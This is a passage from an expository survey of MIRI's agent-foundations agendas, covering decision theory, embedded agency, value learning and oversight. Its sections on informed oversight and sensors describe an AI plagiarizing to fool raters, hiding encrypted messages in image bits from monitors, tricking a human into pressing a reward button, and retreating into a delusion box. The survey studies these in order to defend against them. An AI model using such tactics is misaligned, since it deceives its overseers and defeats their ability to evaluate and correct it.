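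MIRI continued to treat self-reference as one of the basic difficulties. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists it among the obstacles for agents that are part of their own environment. Such an agent has to use a model that fits inside the world it describes, and has to reason about itself as a physical part of that world.

More recent research on tiling has tried to avoid assuming logical omniscience. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends a 2025 tiling result that assumed an agent knows exactly which option its future self will find best. If the agent's knowledge of this is off by up to $\varepsilon$ in expected utility, it can conclude only that no self-modification would gain more than $\varepsilon$ over leaving itself unchanged.

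This error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, or it will be a permanent obstacle. It must also shrink uniformly across all the situations that a self-modification might lead to, so that the agent can't be badly wrong about one while it improves on the others. Logical induction alone doesn't ensure this, because it guarantees learning only for one efficiently computable sequence of sentences at a time, with no limit on how long the learning takes.

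## Decision theory for agents that are part of their world

An agent can't judge whether its successor will choose well without some account of what choosing well means. One simple account is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein thought the difficult step was working out what would happen. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. It will take exactly one action, so comparing that action with the others requires describing a world in which the program returns something it doesn't in fact return. Philosophers call this a counterfactual, and in the 2014 agenda Soares and Fallenstein call for a theory of counterfactuals that always identifies the best available action.

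The coherence theorems concern preferences between lotteries and take for granted which lottery each action leads to. The philosopher James Joyce proved a more general theorem in 1999 that leaves that question open, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Rival decision theories can therefore all recommend maximizing expected utility and still recommend opposite actions.

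*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) assumes for simplicity that the agent's preferences fit a utility function, but adds that the problems arise however the preferences are encoded. This seems right, because an agent with preferential gaps needs just as much to know what would happen if it acted differently. So this part of the 2014 agenda depends less on coherent preferences than its equations suggest.

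### Three theories and two problems

The main theories differ in the probability they give to an outcome $o$ when the agent considers an action $a$:

$$\text{Evidential: } P(o \mid a) \qquad \text{Causal: } P(o \mid do(\text{act}=a)) \qquad \text{Functional: } P(o \mid do(f(x)=a))$$

Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely $o$ would be if one learned that the agent had taken $a$. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, counts only what the action causes. In Judea Pearl's notation, $do$ means that the agent directly sets one variable in a diagram of causes and effects, recomputes the variables downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

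Functional decision theory instead sets the output of $f(x)$, where $f$ is the mathematical function that the agent's decision procedure computes and $x$ is what the agent has observed. If that output changes, so does everything that depends on it, including the outputs of other machines that compute $f$ and the forecasts of anyone who has worked out what $f$ returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. Their colors would not be subjunctively dependent even if both were pink.

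In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. A causal agent assigns the copy a fixed probability $p$ of cooperating. Its expected payoff is 1 higher if it defects, whatever $p$ is, so it defects. An evidential agent cooperates because it treats its own cooperation as proof that the copy will cooperate too. A functional agent cooperates because it reasons that the same function produces both moves, so they must match.

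In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and a closed box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Let $q$ be the causal agent's probability that the closed box is full.

| Theory | Cooperate with copy | Defect against copy | Take one box | Take both boxes |
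|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $2p$ | $2p+1$ | \$1,000,000$q$ | \$1,000,000$q$ + \$1,000 |
| Evidential | 2 | 1 | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| Functional or updateless | 2 | 1 | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print \$999,000 for the evidential agent's one-box figure, but 99% of \$1,000,000 is \$990,000.)

The causal agent defects in the first problem and gets 1 instead of 2. In the second, it takes both boxes and usually gets \$1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is either already in the box or not, and that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted action, whatever reasoning leads to it, and that any agent can take one box.

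Neither problem requires a perfect copy or predictor. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI could easily end up in this position with its own programmers, who know how it works.

### Blackmail, Death and self-repair

Evidential decision theory does well in both problems but fails when an action is only a sign of good news. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an AI that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks the AI for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. Her message explains this rule. Once the AI has the message, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so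 an evidential agent pays, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one. An AI that always pays loses \$100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses \$0.6 million. Causal and functional agents both refuse.

Causal decision theory has trouble with predictors even when no choice can help. Suppose Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow," and can predict which city the man will be in. Fleeing to Aleppo costs \$1,000, and survival is worth \$1,000,000. A causal agent that expects to stay wants to flee, and one that expects to flee wants to stay, because it treats Death's location as fixed. Under Joyce's remedy, the agent ends up almost evenly unsure where it will go. But it then acts as if it had about a 50% chance of survival, so it won't pay \$1 for a truly random coin that would actually give it that chance.

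Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers can't simply leave it to a capable AI to repair such flaws. A causal agent that is about to meet a copy of itself would rewrite itself to cooperate if it could do so before the copying. After the copying, it would see no reason to, since it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. In general, such an agent protects itself only against predictions based on its rewritten code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who works from an older copy of the code. Depending on how the agent draws its causal diagram, it might pay up to \$49 million to *avoid* a modification that would protect it.

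### Choosing before looking

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats a choice as the output of an algorithm, as functional decision theory does. It also has the agent choose a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) without first updating on what it has observed.

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to illustrate why this helps. Alice draws a high or low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents per game. The better policy requires her to hide a low card even though showing it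 would save her money in that game.

Blackmail works similarly. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will do \$1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays \$1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts payment. Causal and evidential agents pay once it is running, which makes them good targets. Functional and updateless agents refuse, so a perfect predictor leaves them alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those who refuse, refusing costs \$1,000,000$\varepsilon$ on average, which is less than the \$1,000 payment if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at an error rate of 0.09% the agent should refuse even after it has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

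### Objections to functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections on his blog in 2018. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists. Schwarz also thought there were simpler ways to build agents that do well in such problems. For instance, agents that follow causal decision theory will cooperate if they care about each other.

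William MacAskill, also a philosopher, gave a starker example in a critique posted on LessWrong in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs \$100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box even though it can see the bomb.

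Defenders replied that an agent disposed to go left saves \$100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases, and that MacAskill considers only the exception. They replied to Schwarz that he puts one theory at a disadvantage by stipulating that the father followed it. If every agent had a father who followed the agent's own theory, most agents whose theory advised against having children would not exist.

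Much of this dispute is about what a decision theory is for. A programmer chooses a design before the agent has seen anything, and at that point a policy that nearly always saves \$100 is attractive. MacAskill was asking what it is rational to do in front of the bomb, and the quality of the policy doesn't settle that. The programmer's question matters more for the 2014 agenda, although the agenda's phrase "best available action" suggests MacAskill's question.

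MacAskill's other main objection, which is harder to set aside, is that whether a physical device computes a given function depends on how one interprets its states. For example, whether a calculator that uses a minus sign for positive numbers computes the same function as a normal one depends on how one reads the sign. The theory's advice also changes abruptly with the predictor's method. The agent should take one box if the predictor simulates it, but both if she relies on a statistical pattern, such as how people from the agent's country usually choose. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that nobody knew how to work out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, and their equations start from a diagram that already includes it.

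### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers can avoid drawing this diagram when the players are programs that can prove things about each other. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which two programs play a game after reading each other's source code and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple example is for both players to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect.

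*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about their opponents. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

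When two FairBots meet, it may seem that each could wait for the other and both defect. Let $A$ mean that the first cooperates and $B$ that the second does, and let $\Box$ mean "Peano arithmetic proves that". By their design, $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would include a proof of each, so

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

Löb's theorem then gives a proof of $A \land B$, so both programs cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. A player who replaces one FairBot with another program can get a payoff of at most 2, since the other FairBot cooperates only with a program that cooperates back.

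FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a mistake. Their PrudentBot adds a second condition for cooperating, a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. It searches for the second proof in a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, Peano arithmetic cannot rule out a false proof that the defector cooperates, so it cannot prove that PrudentBot itself would defect against the defector.

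Löb's theorem, the obstacle to trusting a successor, makes cooperation possible here. Researchers still use the result, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the FairBot equilibrium again. But the setup requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues claimed only that such cooperation is possible, not practical. They also found no useful sense in which PrudentBot is optimal, because for any two programs of this type that ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other.

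### Why an agent might take \$5 over \$10

Soares and Fallenstein described a proof-based version of updateless decision theory. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy would lead to each one, and follows the first such policy it finds. It doesn't have to locate itself or its copies in the world, because the proof search does this.

The trouble is that in logic a false statement implies everything. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10. It looks for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to more money, takes the \$5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the \$10. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0".

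1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$. The agent will find it, given enough time, and take the \$5.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true. So is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and an if-statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent's theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves that $S$ is true if $S$ has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves $S$, and the agent takes the \$5.

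Searching for proofs from shortest to longest works in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to predict, a misleading proof may be shorter than the right one.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't reliably help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent that expects to take \$1 over \$100 unless a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits, which would mean a \$1,000 medical bill. It treats taking the \$100 as evidence that it will face the bill, so it takes the \$1. Another remedy is to have the agent try actions at random to learn what they lead to. But an action nobody could have predicted can have different consequences from the same action taken predictably. An agent applying for a job as a security guard might get away with a single random theft, but an interviewer who can read its code won't hire it if its policy is to steal.

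Demski and Garrabrant argue that people easily choose the larger sum, but nobody can explain in general how they do it. They don't expect real machines to pass up the \$10. The missing theory is one of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what follows if a given algorithm returned something that, as a matter of logic, it doesn't.

### The boundary in Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An agent also needs a model of the world to evaluate its actions in. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction gives an ideal answer for an observer outside the world, who sees a sequence of bits one at a time and has to predict the next. As in the simplified version of AIXI for the Jupiter-sized computer, the observer's hypotheses are programs. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ until it gets a bit wrong, and is then dropped. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence,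 the observer's total surprise is at most 1,000 bits, where an event the observer gave probability $p$ counts as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

Hutter's full AIXI also acts, one step at a time. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step, and $T$ is a universal computer that runs program $q$ on the agent's actions. As in Shannon's account of chess, the formula alternates between the agent's best move and the world's possible replies, but here it averages over the replies.

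In this picture the agent and the world exchange only actions, observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and compare them to a person playing a video game. Without the boundary, several things go wrong:

- The agent isn't in any of its hypotheses. AIXI is uncomputable, while every world it considers is computable. Its formula also lets it go on choosing actions whatever happens to the machine that runs it, so it doesn't take into account that a plan might destroy the machine.
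- The true world may not be among the hypotheses either. An agent that is smaller than the world can't store an exact model of it. The bound on surprise still holds relative to the hypotheses it does have, but its beliefs may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and the known proofs that AIXI *acts* well no longer apply.
- The model is part of what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody mapping the future route of a road whose builders will look at the map and build something else. No map can then be accurate.

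Naturalized induction is the problem of finding a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory for an agent inside the world. In the 2014 agenda, this involves working out which environments contain a given algorithm, how to weight simpler environments more heavily, and how to score the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent has problems AIXI doesn't have, so a good approximation to AIXI would leave those problems unsolved. Their objection isn't that AIXI is too slow to run, since they are happy to study ideals that nobody could run.

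### How *Embedded Agency* regrouped the problems

Demski and Garrabrant presented these difficulties as parts of one problem, how to understand an agent made of the same material as its surroundings. Their survey, first published online in 2018, divides this problem into four areas. The table below shows roughly how the topics of the 2014 agenda fit into them.

| Area in *Embedded Agency* | What makes it hard | Topics from the 2014 agenda |
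|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The world isn't a function that takes the agent's action as input | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | The agent is smaller than the world it models | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | The agent can improve itself or build a smarter successor | Vingean reflection, corrigibility, value learning |
| Subsystem alignment | The agent consists of parts that may work against each other | None |

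Robust delegation brings together topics from all three divisions of the 2014 agenda. A person or a machine faces similar problems when handing a task to a more capable system, so the heading covers both teaching an AI human goals and trusting a successor. Subsystem alignment is a new heading, but it covers a danger Taylor had described in 2017, that a subsystem may come to pursue its own goals.

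### Which problems remain open

Logical induction made substantial progress on one of these topics, but no comparable result exists for logical counterfactuals. Functional decision theory assumes an account of them is available, and the proof-based approach gets them wrong. There is also no established standard for judging decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does best in all "fair" problems, roughly those where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they couldn't define fairness formally.

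Combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty is also an unsolved problem. Choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the agent can foresee every situation, but an agent with limited time to think keeps thinking of possibilities it hadn't considered.

Bargaining raises a further difficulty, because an agent can do worse by being better at prediction. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to at most 10. A person who knows only that the other player is an excellent predictor can safely write 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1.

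Naturalized induction was still a research topic in 2025. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state the usual complaints about AIXI precisely and prove that the failures occur. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which removes part of the boundary between agent and environment.

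Soares and Fallenstein had considered what to do if these problems proved too hard to solve in time. Programmers might have the AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted given more time to think. But the AI would have to use whatever theory it started with to make that decision too.

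## Learning what the operators want

An agent with a flawless decision theory can still do harm if it has the wrong goals, and it can have the wrong goals even if it understands what its designers wanted. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of people who use contraceptives even though they know that sex feels good because pleasure led their ancestors to reproduce. Designers therefore have to build a system that works out the intended goals and adopts them. Four problems in the 2016 agenda concern how a system could learn such goals from examples, imitation, approval or sensors, any of which can mislead it.

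### Examples that fit more than one rule

Taylor and colleagues introduced inductive ambiguity identification with a well-known story, which they called a parable, so it isn't evidence about a real system. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well with so little data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to judge brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor's group about a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The slides for different bugs were made on different days, and the classifier relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides.

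A better tank classifier would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds, and would ask its operators about it. The 2014 agenda describes the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a training set labels happy people "good" and needlessly suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and an agent that learned this rule might build a lot of smiling animatronics. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a system could find the dimensions on which its training data give no information. They also thought the system should use some intelligence to judge which gaps matter, since people care a great deal whether the human-shaped things are human and hardly at all whether there is a breeze.

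Taylor and colleagues kept the name and the idea of asking the operators. Their version covers classifiers in general, so they could compare existing methods. Neural networks did badly because they tend to be overconfident. A Bayesian classifier can become unsure at the right moment, but only if it already has a variable for whether light levels matter. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. That wasn't enough for Taylor and colleagues, who wanted a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

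### Learners that know what they know

The method closest to what they wanted is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Taylor explained as a game in the talk that MIRI published. Let $H$ be a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability $h(x)$ that a person would answer "yes" for example $x$. One of them, $h^*$, is correct. Whenever a new example comes in, the learner has two options:

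- Give a probability $\hat y$. If $|\hat y - h^*(x)| > \varepsilon$, the learner loses the game.
- Output $\bot$, meaning that the example is ambiguous. A person then labels it.

The learner has to avoid losing without using $\bot$ too often. It keeps all the hypotheses that have done well so far and answers only when they agree to within $\varepsilon$.

In the tank story, suppose training leaves two hypotheses, one that the label depends on the type of tank and another that it depends on brightness. Both imply that an American tank under clouds is American, so the learner gives that answer. They disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks a person for the label. When the person answers "American", the learner drops the brightness hypothesis and never has to ask again. If labels are reliable, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with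 $n$ hypotheses asks at most $n-1$ questions. This limit holds for any order of examples, even one chosen by an adversary.

This works only if the set contains a correct hypothesis. Suppose the army wants captured Soviet tanks, now in American service, to count as American, which neither hypothesis allows for. The learner sees a captured tank under clouds and asks, and a person labels it American. The tank-type hypothesis predicted "Soviet", so the learner drops it and keeps brightness. It then labels every American tank in sunshine as Soviet, with full confidence and without asking.

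Taylor thought the true hypothesis would never be among those a real system considers, since the universe is too big for the system to represent in full. Efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. A variant that tolerates some mismatch between the hypotheses and the truth may need exponentially more labels as the number of dimensions grows, even for linear hypotheses.

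She was working on a weaker requirement. Let $Q(f)$ be the probability the system gives to a labeling rule $f$, and let $P(f)$ be the unknown "true" probability. The grain-of-truth assumption is that, for some number $k$,

$$Q(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every } f$$

If $L(f)$ is the harm the system would do under rule $f$, it follows that

$$\sum_f P(f)L(f) \;\le\; k\sum_f Q(f)L(f)$$

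So if $k$ is 1,000, a system that keeps its own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million keeps the true chance below one in a thousand. The system must also do its job almost as well as if it knew $P$, so it can't ask about everything. Taylor reported preliminary signs that this was possible in some settings. However, nobody can check the value of $k$ without knowing $P$.

### Imitating a person

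A system that asks whenever it is unsure is less autonomous. Taylor and colleagues considered an extreme version of this idea, in which the system's only objective is to do what a trusted person would do after thinking about it for a while. If this worked, the result would be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities.

MIRI's chart lists no 2014 counterpart to robust human imitation. The nearest topic is operator modeling, which requires a system to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behavior. It assumes that the person is roughly maximizing that function, although people are often irrational or ill-informed. A system that imitates people doesn't need this assumption, but it also copies their mistakes.

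Designers would need a score that goes up whenever the imitation gets better. One candidate is a generative adversarial network, in which an imitator produces answers and a distinguisher guesses whether each came from the imitator or a person. If the distinguisher can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to be grammatical. In her talk, Taylor asked how much smarter the distinguisher would have to be to catch everything the imitator might hide, but didn't have an answer. A literal-minded system might also operate on the trusted person's brain to find out what they would have done.

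Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would work for very difficult tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engine design. Developers have since built capable language models by first training them to predict human-written text, so imitation scaled better than this argument suggests. This method resembles part of the 2016 agenda but did not result from it, and it lacks the statistical guarantees that Taylor and colleagues were looking for.

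### Approval-directed agents

A person can often recognize good work that they couldn't have done themselves. Paul Christiano therefore proposed agents that do what a person would approve of. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a machine, Arthur, and his human overseer, Hugh. Arthur chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

where $R(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$ if he considered it at length. This looks like expected utility, but Hugh rates the action, so its consequences count only as far as he can foresee them. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win.

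The less able of the two therefore limits Arthur's decisions. Christiano suggested several ways around this. Because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, he can oversee many copies of Arthur, and he can be imagined with far more time, computers and assistants than he really has. He could also rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and many such steps could together form a system smarter than he is. Arthur could then help him oversee a more powerful successor.

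Christiano saw several advantages in such agents. They don't lock in their designers' early decisions, since Arthur can correct flaws in his own design and will look for them if Hugh wants him to. They should also fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who might fix it.

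Hugh still has to rate Arthur's actions carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur stays.

A harder question is whether anyone can build Arthur without creating goals inside him. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need to plan, and the planning process may have its own goals. Christiano hoped Arthur could also use approval to make his internal decisions, and thought this was probably the most important question to follow up. Taylor later raised a similar worry about subsystems that reason in ways their designers don't understand.

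*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, is a more recent proposal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it among Google DeepMind's work as "Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback". Like the approval-directed agent, MONA combines approval with a short planning horizon, but this similarity doesn't show that the idea came from there.

### Why a cleverer overseer can miss a flaw

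Approval is useful only if the overseer can tell good work from bad. Suppose a system writes novels and the overseer rates them. The system might copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. The overseer would notice if they compared the two books, but they don't know which book to compare. The system needn't be clever to do this, because plagiarizing a book is easier than detecting the plagiarism.

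Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more exactly. A weak agent A produces an output $y$, and a stronger agent B gives it a reward $B(y)$, which is B's estimate of the true value $U(y)$. If A can't improve on B's estimate, A does best by making $U(y)$ as high as it can. But A may have thoughts while choosing $y$ that B never has. Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in half of its grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but it doesn't know which solution A found, and most of its own solutions don't match A's half, so it can't tell whether that half belongs to a solution.

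Taylor and colleagues also describe a system that is supposed to draw cats but might hide encrypted messages in the least significant bits of its pictures. To an overseer without the recipient's private key, these bits look as random as those of a picture with no message, so the overseer has to give both pictures the same score.

A comment on the Arbital page notes that the Sudoku solver can prove its work is good by showing the rest of the grid, while there is no short proof that a picture hides nothing, even though there is one when it hides something. Plagiarism is like the picture, because a system can name the book it copied but can't go through every book it didn't copy. The overseer therefore needs a way to make the system produce evidence against itself.

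Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. If the action is writing a novel, the report could list the works the novel borrows from. Training would have to reward informative reports even when they lower the action's score. Nobody knows what form a report should take if it has to reveal plagiarism, hidden messages and problems the designers did not anticipate. A system rewarded for information may also choose actions because they give it a lot to report.

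Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tried to manage with an overseer who rarely catches anything. If cheating gains $g$ and the overseer detects it with probability $p$, a penalty $F$ deters it when

$$pF > (1-p)\,g$$

If one concealment in a thousand is detected, the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain. Saunders assumed that designers can describe a set of hints in which at least one would always expose the concealment, and that the system understands how the penalty works. The second assumption may fail for a reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards it has received and might never have been caught. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a related plan in which the system must also explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for. The overseers thoroughly check a random sample of the explanations and severely punish any that seem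 subversive.

The 2014 agenda has no version of informed oversight. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with no incentive to deceive, and didn't consider the problem solved if an agent tried to deceive and failed.

### A sandwich and a picture of one

Sensors can be fooled as easily as overseers. Suppose designers want a system to put food in a room, and train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A fake that fools all three earns the same reward as real food. Adding sensors makes the fake harder to produce, but Taylor and colleagues didn't expect that to be enough for a highly capable system. They wanted a system that would not rate fooling every sensor highly, even if it knew how to do it.

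Their proposal starts with a system that has learned a model of the world, in which each possible situation is a state $S$. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record the state $G$ that the system believes the world is in. A function $\varphi$ reduces each state to a short list of numbers. The utility of a state is then

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S)-\varphi(G)\rVert^2$$

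which is highest when $S$ looks just like $G$ as far as $\varphi$ is concerned. The designers never have to define a sandwich, but $\varphi$ has to record the difference between a sandwich and a fake. Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing $\varphi$ so that it helps predict what the system would observe in the future after various actions.

| State | What the system has done | What it observes now | What it observes if it moves the camera |
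|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a sandwich in the room | A sandwich | A sandwich |
| B | Put a photo in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button | A sandwich | A sheet of paper |
| C | Replaced its sensors with a simulation | A sandwich | A sandwich |

Since A and B lead to different observations, a $\varphi$ that is good at prediction should separate them. But it doesn't separate A from C, because the simulation, known as a delusion box, can produce exactly the observations that a real sandwich would, whatever the system does next. Building a delusion box is harder than making a sandwich, but it might be easier than doing a very difficult task.

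Taylor and colleagues' response was to take the past into account. Let $C'$ be the state just before the system enters the simulation. It could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so $\varphi(C')$ should be some large distance $D$ from $\varphi(A)$. If the designers allow $\varphi$ to change by at most $\delta$ in one step, then by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert\varphi(C)-\varphi(A)\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert\varphi(C')-\varphi(A)\rVert-\lVert\varphi(C)-\varphi(C')\rVert \;\ge\; D-\delta$$

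and the delusion box scores worse than the sandwich. They offered this as an idea to explore, and it has an obvious weakness. The bound covers a single step. After $k$ steps inside the simulation, it has fallen to $D-k\delta$, so a patient system might get the full score in the end.

### Finding diamonds in an arbitrary program

The corresponding problem in the 2014 agenda is ontology identification, as in the example of the Jupiter-sized computer that had to make diamond. The programmer had an exact definition of the goal, but the computer's model of the world could be any program. Soares and Fallenstein also asked which kinds of model would make it possible to find the things a goal refers to.

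Taylor and colleagues changed both the model and the goal in this problem. They assumed that the system had learned its model by known methods, and they specified the goal with an example instead of the definition that Soares and Fallenstein used. This gives researchers a method to try, but success with sandwiches in one room wouldn't show them how to find diamonds under unfamiliar physics. The 2014 problem is general enough to cover the diamond case but doesn't suggest a method.

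Under the heading of value specification, Soares and Fallenstein considered having a system learn its goal from labeled examples. Labels attached to parts of the system's world-model may stop making sense when the model changes, while with labels attached to observations, the system first has to work out what in the world they refer to. The sandwich proposal takes on both difficulties.

Formal work on the subject had also got stuck on the ontology problem. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard had each tried to extend AIXI so that it learns a utility function over states of the world. Programmers would have to supply a definition of a state, a prior over utility functions, and a rule connecting utilities with observations. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that in some cases an agent can treat reward as evidence about the utility function rather than as the goal itself, which provides the rule.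 But the ontology problem remains because programmers still have to define a state.

### Reward modeling

The clearest case of documented influence is DeepMind's research plan *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which lists both MIRI agendas among the works whose problem definitions it builds on. In reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's actions, a model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. The user doesn't have to judge every action, and researchers can study the agent's goal separately from how well the agent pursues it.

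The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce the right behavior. The second assumption is consistent with the plagiarism example, because judging a novel may be easier than writing a good one even though passing off a stolen one is easier than catching the thief. But that assumption is not enough for reward modeling, because the agent will look for whatever the user fails to catch.

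For tasks too complex for the user to judge, Leike and colleagues proposed applying the method recursively, so that agents trained this way help the user evaluate the next one. They also argued that a suitable reward function must exist, since one could reward the agent whenever its whole history is acceptable. This function is constructed in the same way as the utility function for Shah's twitching robot, and the argument leaves open whether anyone could find or learn it.

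### Eliciting latent knowledge

MIRI and Christiano influenced each other. Taylor and colleagues wrote that conversations with him had inspired some of their topics. Informed oversight was originally his problem, so his later work on it doesn't show that the 2016 agenda had an effect. According to Filan (2021), Christiano worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team, and by 2021 was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

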